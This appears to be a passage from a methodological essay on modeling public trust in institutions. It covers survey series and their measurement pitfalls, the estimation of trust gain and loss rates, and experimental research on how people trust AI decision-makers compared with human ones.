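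Trust collapsed further in Greece. In the Eurobarometer, more than 50% of Greeks tended to trust their government in 2004, the year of the Athens Olympics, but only 7% did in 2012, at the depth of the country's economic depression. Trust has risen unsteadily since then, peaking at no more than 37% in 2015 and 2020. The OECD suggests that public perceptions lag behind improvements in the economy and public services.

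Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed adults in all 50 US states and found that the share with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals dropped from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. In Gallup's series, confidence in the medical system rose from 36% in 2019 to 51% in 2020, early in the pandemic, then was back at 36% in 2024 and fell to 28% in 2026. Starting a model in 2020 would set its baseline at an unusual peak and greatly overstate how much of the later fall was due to bad events.

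### Parliaments down, police up

Researchers long disagreed about whether trust was declining around the world, partly because they studied different institutions. Valgarðsson and colleagues pooled 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, with 5.3 million respondents, and estimated separate trends for six institutions. In democracies between 1990 and 2019, trust in parliaments fell by about 8 percentage points and trust in governments by about 7. Trust in the civil service rose by about 5 points and trust in the police by about 12. Trust in courts and the legal system hardly changed.

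These figures assume a straight-line trend. A method that allows for curves puts the fall in trust in parliaments at 18 points, from 52.5% to 34.5%, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. Most countries had no clear trend, but trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies and rose in only six, including Denmark, Switzerland and New Zealand. In much of Latin America, trust rose until the early 2010s and then fell steeply.

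Valgarðsson and colleagues also found that trust in parliament, government and political parties moved closely together within a country, with correlations above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Trust in the police had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.17 with trust in these three institutions. The OECD reports that trust in a country's public institutions tends to rise and fall together, with larger swings for the national government. Its surveys span only four years, though, and a shared public mood could move trust in all institutions together over that period even if their trust levels diverge over decades.

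A single trend line for "institutional trust" can therefore fail to match the trend for any actual institution. Averaging the global trends for parliaments and police, for example, would show trust rising by about 2 points over those 29 years. Gallup's US average has the same weakness. Between 1998 and 2026, confidence in organized religion fell from 59% to 33%, while confidence in organized labor was 26% in both years.

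Measured trends also depend on which countries and years the surveys cover. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions*, based on polls in more than 140 countries since 2006, finds that median confidence in national governments is about the same as 20 years ago, and that confidence in courts, banks, elections and the military is higher. Valgarðsson and colleagues report global trends only for democracies, from 1990 to 2019.

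These results support modeling trust in elected bodies separately from trust in the institutions that carry out and enforce the law, with a stock for each. A model of trust in the police should use data on the police, even if a longer series exists for the government.

### When the White House changes hands

Many Americans who say they trust the federal government mean that their party is running it. Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025) found that overall trust in the government's branches barely changed between September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and September 2025, when Donald Trump was. But the share of Republicans who trusted the executive branch rose by 83 points to 92%, while only 4% of Democrats still trusted it.

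Smaller partisan reversals appear in surveys about less political subjects. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

Partisan flips in trust are hard to reconcile with a stock that builds slowly. In Pew's polls, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the government in May 2024. By February 9, 2025, twenty days after the inauguration, 15% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans did. No model with a time constant of several years can reproduce this change, and with a time constant of a few weeks, the modeled public would forget a scandal by the next month.

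A better approach is to treat the survey answer as the sum of two parts:

reported trust = underlying trust + bonus if the respondent's party holds the presidency

Suppose the bonus for the president's party is 20 points. Underlying trust in May 2024 was then 15% among Democrats and 11% among Republicans. In September 2025, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans said they trusted the government, so underlying trust was 9% and 6%. It had fallen by 6 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, close to the fall in the overall figure from 22% to 17%. Separating the bonus from underlying trust lets the stock change slowly even when the bonus switches parties after an election.

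The bonus can differ between parties and change over time. Republicans used to react more strongly than Democrats to a change of president, and the gap in trust between the president's supporters and opponents has widened in Gallup's data. Since the 1970s, average trust across Gallup's five measures of the federal government has fallen by 35 points among people who oppose the president's party, by 26 among independents and by only 6 among the president's supporters. A modeler fitting several decades of data should estimate the bonus separately for each party and period.

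According to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), partisanship and people's sense of having a say in politics are the characteristics most strongly linked to trust across its member countries. Trust in US state and local governments depends less on party. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 59% trusted their state government, with a 6-point gap between the parties, and 65% trusted their local government, with an 18-point gap.

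### Changes in the question or the pollster

Gallup asks about "trust" instead of "confidence" in a separate survey each September, and the percentages are much higher. In 2025, 49% of Americans trusted the judicial branch and 32% the legislative branch. In the June survey of the same year, 27% had confidence in the Supreme Court and 10% in Congress, each 22 points lower.

The September figures count people who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", and "a fair amount" is probably easier to agree to than "quite a lot". The judicial branch also includes the lower federal courts, which people may like better than the Supreme Court. The gap between the surveys is therefore not good evidence that Americans trust these institutions without having confidence in them. Many languages use the same word for "trust" and "confidence", as French does with *confiance*. Neither survey captures the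 distinctions that researchers such as Luhmann or Earle and Siegrist draw between trust and confidence, so a modeler shouldn't use one survey for a trust stock and the other for a confidence stock.

The September question has its own trend, and *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports that trust in all three branches had reached record lows by October 2026. The level of trust measured also varies with the wording of the question. A Fox News poll found that 32% of Americans trusted the federal government in 2025, nearly twice Pew's figure for that September. The Daily Beast (2026) reports that the Fox figure had dropped to 25% by June 2026.

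Surveys that ask the same question can get different answers. Pew's table lists readings of 31% from ANES and 17% from CBS News and *The New York Times* for mid-October 2008. ANES interviewed people in person and the news organizations interviewed them by telephone, which may explain part of the gap, since people often answer more positively when they face an interviewer. A modeler who switched from the telephone poll to ANES from one year to the next could record a 14-point rise in trust when trust had not changed.

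A series can also break when its methods change. The General Social Survey moved from mostly in-person interviews to mostly online questionnaires in 2021, during the pandemic, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the new method from real changes in opinion. The OECD did not distinguish between the national and local civil service in 2021 but has done so since, which makes the first reading hard to compare with later ones.

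The safest remedy is to use a single pollster, question and interview method. If that series is too short, the model can include a fixed correction for each source, estimated from periods when two sources overlap. Valgarðsson and colleagues similarly allow each survey question its own typical level in each country.

Smoothed data can also mislead. Our World in Data's *Public trust in the United States government* uses Pew's series, but most of its values are averages of three consecutive polls. The smoothed value for January 2001 is 44%, although that month's poll found 31%, because the average includes a poll taken after the September 11 attacks. A model fitted to the smoothed data would show trust starting to rise eight months before the event that raised it. Pew's table lists the individual polls, which are better for fitting a model.

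### From a percentage to a number between 0 and 1

A modeler has to convert the percentages of people who chose each poll answer into one number for the stock. The conversion method can matter a lot. In the June 2026 Gallup poll, for example, the presidency and organized labor scored almost the same on Gallup's usual measure, at 27% and 26%, but their full distributions of answers were very different.

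| Answer | The presidency | Organized labor |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 16% | 10% |
| Quite a lot | 11% | 16% |
| Some | 17% | 47% |
| Very little | 51% | 21% |
| None (volunteered) | 4% | 1% |
| No opinion | 1% | 5% |

One rule is to count only the top two answers as trust. Among people with an opinion, this gives 27/99 = 0.27 for the presidency and 26/95 = 0.27 for organized labor.

Another is to give each answer a score and take the average. With 1 for "a great deal", 2/3 for "quite a lot", 1/3 for "some" and 0 for the rest,

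the presidency = (16 + 11 × 2/3 + 17 × 1/3) / 99 = 0.29

organized labor = (10 + 16 × 2/3 + 47 × 1/3) / 95 = 0.38

The presidency and organized labor tied under the first rule but are now 0.09 apart, because nearly half the public has some confidence in organized labor while about half has very little in the presidency. Counting "some" as trust widens the gap further, with the presidency at 0.44 and organized labor at 0.77.

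The conversion can also change how fast trust rises and falls in the model. When gain and loss have equal strengths in the event equation, a bad event changes trust T/(1 − T) times as much as a good one. For organized labor, this ratio is 0.38 if only the top two answers count as trust, 0.62 with the average score, and 3.3 if "some" also counts as trust. The modeler could therefore find trust easier to gain than to lose, or the reverse, depending on how "some" is scored.

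The right rule for converting survey answers into a stock depends on how trust affects behavior in the model. If people act once their trust passes a threshold, the stock should be the share of people above it, and the modeler has to decide which answer marks the threshold. If behavior is proportional to trust, the average score is better. Averaging usually assumes that the answers are equally spaced, but this is a guess, and the same scores can't be carried over from one survey to another. The third answer in the World Values Survey, "not very much", sounds more negative than Gallup's "some" and should probably be scored lower.

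Trends appear to be less sensitive than levels to how answers are coded. Valgarðsson and colleagues reduced every question to trust or no trust, and they report nearly identical trends when they used the full scales. But over short periods, the share of people who trust an institution can exaggerate a change. If a tenth of the respondents in an OECD survey lowered their rating from 6 to 5, the share who trust the government would fall by 10 percentage points, but the average rating would fall by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

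Published percentages may also group ratings too coarsely for a modeler to calculate the average rating. In the OECD's 2025 figures, 43% of people rated their national government from 0 to 4, 15% at 5 and 40% from 6 to 10. If everyone chose the lowest rating in their group, the average would be 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, and if everyone chose the highest, it would be 0.66. The OECD's *Survey Methodology* explains how researchers can request the individual answers, from which a modeler can calculate the average.

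## Estimating gain and loss rates from survey data

After putting a survey series on the model's scale, the modeler estimates how fast people gain and lose trust. The statistical methods are well established, but polls measure only the level of trust, and very different rates of gain and loss can produce the same level. The estimates therefore depend heavily on what the modeler adds to the polling data.

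### From an equation to a tested fit

The procedure starts with the choice of a model. De Boef and Keele, in *Taking Time Seriously* (2008), recommend fitting a general equation and simplifying it only if the data allow. With yearly data and one outside influence X, such as unemployment, the equation is

T this year = a + b × (T last year) + c × (X this year) + d × (X last year) + error

The belief equation is the special case in which *d* is zero. Setting *d* to zero when its true value isn't zero biases the other estimates, including the speed of recovery. De Boef and Keele found that only 10 of the 73 political science articles that used this kind of regression between 1995 and 2005 began with a general model or tested their simplifications.

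The number *b* determines how quickly trust recovers. If it is 0.75, trust closes a quarter of the gap to its resting level each year, a time constant of about 3.5 years. A lasting one-unit rise in X eventually changes trust by (c + d)/(1 − b). With c = 0.5 and d = 0.25, the change is 3 units, but only 0.5 appears in the first year. The modeler can let gains and losses differ by splitting X in two, for example into increases and decreases in unemployment, and estimating separate effects for each.

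The next step is to choose a record of good and bad events compiled independently of the trust series, because a modeler who looks for scandals only in years when trust fell will conclude that scandals are very damaging. Peterson, Miller and colleagues (2020), who studied how trust affects Americans' interest in politics, used a fixed list of seven scandals and disasters, from Watergate to Hurricane Katrina, and three military operations. Such a list can help estimate losses, but it has almost no good news from which to estimate gains.

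Economic figures are more useful here because they move in both directions. Stevenson and Wolfers (2011) found that trust in US institutions tends to rise and fall with the economy, although differences between states had much smaller effects. Boskin and colleagues estimated the effects of inflation and unemployment across 34 OECD countries. According to The Republic's *An old-fashioned cure for fading trust in government*, they found that an extra percentage point of inflation lowers trust in government by 1.6 points, and an extra point of unemployment by 1.0.

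The modeler then adds a measurement equation, which links the trust in the model to the answers in the polls:

poll result = underlying trust + party bonus + pollster's correction + sampling error

The party bonus and the pollster's correction keep a change of president or pollster from looking like a change in underlying trust. Peterson and colleagues use a trust series that an algorithm builds from many polls, instead of a fixed correction for each pollster. If one question usually scores 0.9 times as high as another, the algorithm multiplies the second by 0.9 to fill gaps in the first. The resulting series has a value for every quarter, but some values are estimates, and a modeler who treats them as exact will be too confident in the result.

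To fit the model, the modeler tries many combinations of gain and loss rates and keeps those whose predictions come closest to the polls, giving larger samples more weight. The last step is to test the fitted model on several consecutive years that the modeler held back. Holding back scattered polls would make the test too easy, because each could be estimated closely from the polls just before and after it. The model should receive the actual events of the held-back years, because the test is of the rates, not the ability to foresee scandals. It should also do better than the simple forecast that trust will stay where it was in the last poll.

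### One curve, many pairs of rates

If trust falls from 0.50 to 0.46 in a year, the gain may have been 0.02 and the loss 0.06, or the gain 0.10 and the loss 0.14. The survey shows only the net change of −0.04. Economists call this an identification problem, because no amount of data of this kind can show which pair is correct.

The event equation gives total gains and losses but does not separate the number of events from their strength. A resting level of 0.25 and a time constant of 2.5 years imply total gains *gp* of 0.1 a year and total losses *ln* of 0.3. The public might hear of five good and five bad events a year, with bad events three times as strong, or of five good and 15 bad events, all equally strong. Both cases produce the same curve, so telling them apart requires a count of events.

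The count has to be accurate, too. When trust is at rest in the event equation,

l/g = (p/n) × (1 − T)/T

For an agency with trust of 0.5, four bad events a year and eight good ones, the estimated ratio of loss rate to gain rate is 2. If only four of the good events reached the public, the ratio is 1. If the modeler missed four good events, making twelve in all, it is 3. Scandals are much easier to count than successes, so the estimate may depend more on how well events were recorded than on how the public responds to them.

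In a survey series with no long-run trend, the total rise in trust equals the total fall, even if trust falls faster than it builds. The faster loss shows up as a few large falls and many small rises. Over 12 years, for instance, trust might fall by 6 points in three of the years and rise by 2 points in the other nine. Both totals are 18 points, but the average fall is three times the average rise.

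The ANES readings that Bell lists for 1976 to 1996 are a convenient example because trust in the US government was 33% at both the start and the end. From one reading to the next, trust fell five times and rose five times, by an average of 6.6 points in each direction. The largest change was a 13-point fall between 1988 and 1990, but two of the rises were 11 points each.

This doesn't prove that Americans gain and lose trust at the same rate. With readings two years apart, a sharp fall and a partial recovery can merge into one small change. Trust reached 47% in another poll in March 1991, just after the Gulf War, but the ANES readings on either side of the war were 28% and 29%. An uneven pattern wouldn't prove asymmetry either. Even if people weigh good and bad news equally, trust will fall sharply a few times if the bad news is concentrated in a few major events.

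### The 4.4-point limit

Polls also contain random error. If half of the public trusts an institution and a pollster questions 1,000 people at random, the standard error of the result is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 points

A change between two polls contains the error of both, so its standard error is √2 times that of a single poll, or 2.2 points. At the usual 95% level, a change must exceed 1.96 times that figure, or about 4.4 points, before sampling error is an unlikely explanation. This threshold falls to about 3.3 points when only 17% of people trust the institution. But pollsters also weight their samples, which adds error. With Gallup's 4-point margin, for example, the threshold is about 5.7 points.

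Unemployment would have to rise by more than four points to move trust beyond the 4.4-point limit, based on Boskin and colleagues' estimates. A pollster would need about 4,800 people in each of two polls to detect a 2-point change between them.

Noise can make the asymmetry look larger or smaller than it is. In the 12-year example, a modeler who counts only statistically significant changes will find the three falls of 6 points and, most likely, few or none of the nine rises, so trust will appear to fall repeatedly and never recover. Counting every change understates the asymmetry, because sampling error adds false rises and false falls in equal measure. With 1,000 respondents, it shrinks the ratio of the average fall to the average rise from 3 to about 1.6. A modeler can avoid both errors by using every reading and including the sampling error, whose approximate size is known from the sample,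 in the measurement equation.

### After September 11

The largest rapid change in the US series is a rise after the September 11 attacks. In polls by CBS News and *The New York Times*, the share of Americans who trusted the government went from 31% in January 2001 to 55% on October 25. (Gallup found 60% on October 6.) By the following July, the share had fallen to 38%.

In a model with a single stock, this episode implies fast gain and slow loss. The time constant for gains could be at most about three and a half months, even if the attacks had given people reason to trust the government completely. The decline back toward 31% fits a time constant of about seven months. A modeler who estimated the rates from this episode alone would conclude that trust builds at least twice as fast as it falls, and the model would predict a quick recovery from almost any scandal.

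The surge was probably not trust of the usual kind. The attacks were little evidence that the government was performing better, and many people could have seen them as a failure to protect the country. People may also have understood the question differently. Those who normally think of taxes or Congress when asked about "the government in Washington" may have thought of soldiers and rescue workers instead.

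Peterson and colleagues found that Americans usually follow politics less when they trust the government more, apparently because they see less need to keep watch. But in the third quarter of 2001, people reported more trust and their interest in politics also rose, by 1.9 points more than the rest of the model could explain.

However, a short-lived feeling can still be trust. If people became more willing to give the government power over them, as the definition of trust requires, then their trust did rise, even if only briefly. A modeler studying support for emergency measures in late 2001 would be wrong to leave the surge out.

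The party figures show that the surge was more than a partisan reaction. Between January and late October, trust rose from 26% to 47% among Democrats, although their party had just lost the White House. Part of the rise among Republicans, from 38% to 70%, was probably the usual bonus for the president's party, because the January poll took place three days before George W. Bush's inauguration. By July 2003, trust had fallen back to 25% among Democrats but was still 51% among Republicans.

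A model can hold both a slow stock and a fast rally by adding one more term to the measurement equation:

reported trust = underlying trust + party bonus + rally

The rally jumps when the country comes under attack or goes to war, and then fades. In the simplest version, underlying trust stays at 31%, the party bonus is zero, and the rally is 24 points on October 25 and fades with a time constant of seven months.

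| CBS News and *New York Times* poll | Observed | Model |
|---|---|---|
| October 25, 2001 | 55% | 55% |
| December 7, 2001 | 48% | 51% |
| January 24, 2002 | 46% | 47% |
| July 13, 2002 | 38% | 38% |
| September 2, 2002 | 38% | 37% |
| July 27, 2003 | 36% | 32% |

The fit is good until late 2002, but the October and July 2002 values match because the size and the time constant were chosen to fit them. A continuing Republican bonus would explain about all of the shortfall in 2003.

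A modeler can also use a rally term to explain away any rise that the rest of the model can't account for, so the modeler should decide in advance which events trigger one and test the term on an episode left out of the fit. In polls by ABC News and *The Washington Post*, trust fell from 45% in March 1991, just after the Gulf War, to 35% that October. With the seven-month time constant and a resting level of 28%, the ANES figure from before the war, the model predicts 34% for October. With a resting level of 38%, the ABC/*Post* figure from January 1990, it predicts 40%, so the test is encouraging only if the lower resting level is right.

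### Published estimates of persistence

Political scientists' estimates of how long changes in trust last vary widely. Peterson and colleagues tested quarterly US data from 1973 to 2014 and found evidence that trust is "integrated", which means that shocks to it never fade. If so, trust has no fixed resting level, and it recovers from a scandal only if something else raises it.

That can't be literally true of a percentage, which has to stay between 0 and 100, and the 2001 rally did fade. The tests also can't easily distinguish a permanent shock from one that fades slowly. With a time constant of ten years, 97.5% of a shock remains after one quarter, and 41 years of data may not be enough to distinguish that from 100%. The series plausibly mixes brief rallies with changes that last for decades.

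Peterson and colleagues also report a half-life of five quarters. It describes how fast interest in politics returns to the level that trust implies, so a modeler should not use it as the recovery time of trust.

One explanation for lasting changes is that the resting level itself moves. Keele (2007), in *Social Capital and the Dynamics of Trust in Government*, asked why trust never returned to its 1950s and 1960s levels even when government performance improved. Performance and social capital (people's ties to their communities and trust in one another) both affected trust in government, but social capital appeared to account for the decline over 40 years. In the belief equation, better government performance was raising trust toward a resting level that was falling.

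Wolak and Palus (2010), in *The Dynamics of Public Confidence in U.S. State and Local Government*, estimated how much of the gap between confidence and its resting level closes each year. Their results range from 24% to 63%, equivalent to time constants of 3.6 years and 1 year. Much of the difference comes from which other influences the equation includes. For state government, the rate was 24% when the only other influence was confidence in the national government, and 63% when they included people's satisfaction with life, their views on policy and their confidence in the economy. Confidence appears to follow its resting level quickly when that level can move with these influences, but the same data look like slow recovery when the equation leaves them out.

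A modeler who uses one of these rates therefore has to use the rest of the equation too. The rates are also imprecise, because they are estimated from only 28 to 37 yearly observations. The standard error of the 24% estimate is about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero. Wolak and Palus also use a single rate for rises and falls, so their results can't show whether loss is faster than gain.

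### Other reasons for slow recovery

Trust might recover slowly even if no individual is slow to forgive, possibly because new generations replace old ones. If adult life lasts about 60 years, roughly one adult in 60 is new each year. If the newcomers trust institutions 20 points less than the people they replace, average trust falls by a third of a point a year, although nobody has changed their mind. This could explain a drift over decades but not the 17-point fall between 1972 and 1974. Citrin and Stoker, in a 2018 review, find some support for generational change as a cause of declining trust in the United States and Europe. They note that young people now tend to trust government less than their elders do, the opposite of the pattern in the 1960s.

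A crisis may also have a lasting effect on the trust of people who are young when it happens. In City Press Office's *Mishandled public health and other disasters erode young people's trust in politicians*, the economists Cevat Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka combined surveys from 140 countries with records of epidemics since 1970. People with high exposure to an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 were later 5.1 percentage points less likely to have confidence in their government. The effect lasted nearly two decades on average and was twice as large if the government at the time was weak. People who were younger or older during the epidemic showed no such effect.

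Even so, this would barely show in a national series. If people aged 18 to 25 are about an eighth of adults, a loss of 5.1 points among them lowers the average by only about 0.6 points. Similar effects may not follow other crises. Valgarðsson (2024), in *The recession generation?*, looked for a lasting loss of trust among people who were young during the 2008 financial crisis and found the expected pattern in only three cases. Such studies also have their own identification problem. A person's age is the survey year minus the birth year, so fully separating the effects of age, period and generation requires a further assumption.

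A modeler can check whether generational replacement explains the slow change in trust by plotting trust over time for each decade of birth. If it does, each group's line should be nearly flat. If people are instead slow to forgive, the lines should fall and recover together.

Partisanship can also hold trust down. Citrin and Stoker found almost no trust in government among people who opposed the president's party, and trust among independents was nearly as low. Suppose a third of adults support the president's party and only 10% of everyone else trusts the government. Even if 60% of the president's supporters trust it, the national figure is only 27%. An improvement in the government's conduct might never show up in the average, so the modeler should fit supporters, opponents and independents separately.

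News coverage is harder to assess. If the press reports more scandals than it used to, the public hears about more bad events even if officials behave no worse. A model that counts only the scandals themselves will overestimate *l*, because the extra losses will look like greater public sensitivity. Counting news stories as well would help. Citrin and Stoker point out that partisan outlets have multiplied since 2000, but they thought researchers had not yet established how this affected trust.

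### A range instead of a number

Given these problems, a modeler should report a range for the asymmetry ratio, along with the event record and assumptions behind it. The modeler should first check whether the method can recover a known ratio. To do this, they simulate trust with chosen rates, add sampling error like that in a real poll, fit the model to the synthetic data, and repeat the process several hundred times.

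Suppose trust is about 50%, and each good event raises it by half a percentage point while each bad one lowers it by one point, so the true ratio of loss to gain is 2. The public hears of about eight good and four bad events a year, with the numbers varying at random. If a modeler has 40 yearly polls of 1,000 people and relates each year's change in trust to that year's events, a rough calculation puts about 95% of estimates of the ratio between 1.1 and 3.6. With 4,000 people in each poll, the range is about 1.5 to 2.7. These figures assume a perfect record of events and no other influences on trust, so real estimates will be less precise.

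The modeler should also simulate data with equal gain and loss rates and see how often the method wrongly finds an asymmetry. Fitting the model with half of the good or bad events left out shows how much the result depends on a complete count.

The last step is to check which conclusions hold across the whole range. Take the agency with trust of 0.5 and four bad events a year, and suppose that total losses are 0.08 a year. The ratio could be 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the public hears of four, eight or twelve good events a year. In all three cases, preventing one bad event a year raises the resting level to 0.57, while adding one good event raises it to 0.56, 0.53 or 0.52 respectively. Within this equation, preventing the bad event is better in all three cases, but its advantage could range from less than 0.02 to about 0.05.

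Forecasts of recovery depend much more on whether and how fast the effect of a shock fades. If a scandal costs this agency 10 points and its effect fades with a time constant of 1 year, less than 1 point of the loss remains after three years. With a time constant of 3.6 years, more than 4 points remain. If shocks are permanent, as the tests by Peterson and colleagues suggest, all 10 points remain. A modeler who gives a date for recovery should therefore show how much it changes under each of these assumptions.

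## How people gain and lose trust in AI decision-makers

The rates discussed so far come from institutions that people run. No decades-long survey series covers AI-run institutions, in which AI systems make most of the substantive decisions, so a modeler has to decide whether the same rates apply. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, assume only as a working hypothesis that people update their trust in AI much as they update their trust in each other, and say the parameters need calibrating for each setting.

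The most useful experiments compare how people respond to the same advice or the same error from a human and from an AI system. Starting trust, loss of trust after an error, and recovery need separate estimates, because AI may do better than humans on one and worse on another.

### Starting trust depends on the task

Citizens seem to start with less trust in AI than in officials. Ingrams and colleagues studied how citizens see AI in government decisions (*In AI we trust?*, 2022). According to Balepur and colleagues' summary, citizens see algorithmic decision-makers as less competent, less honest and less benevolent than human ones. These are roughly the three parts of perceived trustworthiness that Mayer and colleagues distinguish, so modeling each part as a separate stock would not remove AI's disadvantage.

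Investors can trust an AI adviser more than human experts. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 189 South Koreans with experience of investment funds the same recommendation from either certified financial experts or an AI robo-advisor. Average trust on a 7-point scale was 4.79 for the AI and 4.44 for the experts. Psychologists call this preference "algorithm appreciation" and its opposite "algorithm aversion".

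Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences between tasks. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes their meta-analysis of 163 studies covering 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI only when they thought both that it was more capable than humans and that the task did not require attention to their personal circumstances. For example, they tend to favor it for detecting fraud but not for therapy or job interviews.

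The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the average preference in standard deviations, with the tasks split at the median on each question. A positive number means people preferred AI.

| | Impersonal task | Personal task |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability above the median | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI capability below the median | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Higher capability goes with 0.90 standard deviations more trust for impersonal tasks, but only 0.04 more for personal ones. If trust on a 0–1 scale has a standard deviation of about 0.2, those gains are 0.18 and 0.01. Better AI may therefore greatly increase trust in a tax agency's fraud detection but barely increase trust in a benefits office's judgments about disabled claimants. This is tentative because the table compares different tasks rather than following one task as AI improves. Results also vary a lot within each group. Even for impersonal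 tasks at which people rated AI highly, the 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.26 to +0.66.

The articles in that analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so hardly any participants had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a mild average aversion to AI (−0.21) across 440 effects and 76,142 people. The aversion approached zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgments of competence, and was weaker in more realistic studies. A starting value from a 2015 experiment is therefore probably too low for a model that begins in 2026.

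The two meta-analyses contradict each other about robots. *Not all AI is created equal* finds that people respond most negatively to robots, while Qin, Lu and colleagues find people more favorable to robots than to algorithms without a body. Until someone explains the conflict, a modeler has no good reason to give a robot a different starting level of trust from a computer program.

Patients' trust in medical AI fits the pattern for personal tasks. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a 2025 review, cites evidence that patients generally trust human physicians much more than AI systems, even when they know the physician is more likely to make a biased error.

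Some modelers might save money by using language models in place of survey respondents, but this could bias their results. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), all eight language models gave humans higher trust ratings than algorithms, by an average of 5 to 31 points depending on the model. The eight include Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are over two years old, and newer models may give different ratings. Still, simulated respondents like these would show a strong aversion to algorithms that recent experiments on people no longer find.

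### Loss after the same mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies, people decided whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. The fourth study is the most relevant to institutions because the human forecaster was someone other than the participant. In it, 354 people bet on forecasts of how well MBA applicants had later done. Beforehand, some saw 15 forecasts by the model, some saw 15 by the other person, some saw both and some saw neither.

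People who saw no forecasts rated their confidence in the statistical model at 3.30 out of 5 and in the other person at 3.11. Those who saw only the model's forecasts rated it at 2.86, and those who saw only the person's forecasts rated that person at 2.79. These ratings were 0.44 lower for the model and 0.32 lower for the person, a ratio of 1.4, although the person's errors were about 15% larger. Between everyone who saw a forecaster's forecasts and everyone who did not, the difference was about 0.43 for the model and 0.18 for the person, a ratio of 2.4.

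High expectations of machines, which would make their errors more surprising, explain little here. People started with only slightly more confidence in the algorithm than in the person (0.58 versus 0.53 on a 0–1 scale). A careful learner with equally firm beliefs about both would lose only 1.1 times as much confidence in the algorithm as in the person after the same failure.

People's bets favored the human more than their confidence ratings did. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who watched both forecasters saw the algorithm do better, yet these people were among the least likely to bet on it. Most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human. A model that calculates reliance from trust alone would have overestimated how many of them chose the algorithm.

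Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, also say that after an error, people trust and use algorithms less than they do humans. But people may penalize algorithms partly for being new. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 Americans about a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm missed 16 of the 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. Half were told that colleges normally use human officers, and the other half that colleges normally use algorithms. Everyone rated how serious and worrying the error was, from 1 to 6.

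| Usual decision-maker | Error by algorithm | Error by human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officer | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

When the algorithm was the usual choice, the gap narrowed mostly because people judged the human more harshly. They judged the algorithm only slightly less harshly. In a second study, about faults in loudspeakers, the two changes contributed about equally. So as AI becomes normal in government, people may lose more trust in the remaining human officials for each mistake, and a modeler who only lowers the AI's loss rate over time would miss this.

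The effect on choices was larger. When humans were the norm, 55% of participants still recommended human officers after an officer made an error, and 11% still recommended algorithms after an algorithm made one. When algorithms were the norm, the figures were 18% and 19%. But these participants had only read that algorithms were the norm, and living with them for ten years might have a different effect.

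In the most direct test with repeated advice, AI lost less trust than human experts did. Kim and Park (2024), in *Trust Dynamics in Financial Decision Making*, had 157 people forecast a stock price for 30 rounds. In each round they made a forecast, received advice labeled as coming from "AI" or a "human expert", and could revise their forecast. The advice was the same under both labels. Kim and Park measured how far people moved toward the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

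After the price jumped permanently, this weight fell from 0.475 to 0.324 for the human expert and from 0.463 to 0.397 for AI. When the price jumped for a single period and then returned to its old pattern, neither weight changed significantly. A modeler could represent this by making a persistent failure reduce trust much more than an isolated one.

Kim and Park conclude that trust in human experts is more fragile, but their regression does not test this. It has no term for the general change after the jump, so its coefficient of −0.151 is the fall among people with a human adviser. The falls for human and AI advisers differ by about 0.09, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives this difference a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment still gives some reason to doubt that AI always loses more trust.

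How obvious a mistake is probably affects trust more than whether a person or an algorithm made it. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments, one with a large language model in a reasoning task. Mistakes that a layperson could spot put people off more than equally wrong ones that were harder to notice. After a blatant mistake, people avoided another person much as they avoided an algorithm.

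A model that links trust to accuracy can miss the effect of blatant errors. Suppose two AI systems each decide 95% of benefit claims correctly. One makes subtle errors of law, and the other occasionally rejects a living claimant as dead. The public would probably lose far more trust in the second, so the modeler should count blatant errors separately instead of using the error rate.

### Recovery after an error

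Han and Ko also tracked 294 people's trust in financial advice over three rounds. The first recommendation was good. In the second round, some participants received a bad one and saw the loss it caused, and their trust dropped sharply compared with that of people who still received good advice. Before the third round, some of those who had received the bad advice read an explanation of what had gone wrong and how to interpret later advice. Their trust recovered more than that of people who got no explanation, and Han and Ko report signs that it ended above its original level.

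Those tests compare bad advice with good, and explained errors with unexplained ones, so they do not show whether trust in AI recovers faster than trust in a human adviser. The whole sequence took 15 to 20 minutes. An explanation may work less well after a real loss of money or benefits.

Research on robots is less encouraging. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which robots apologized, denied fault, made promises or explained themselves after errors. None of these strategies returned trust to its earlier level. However, the robots kept making errors, which may have left too little time for repair, while Han and Ko's system made only one error. Both results would make sense if explanations help the first time but become less effective when repeated.

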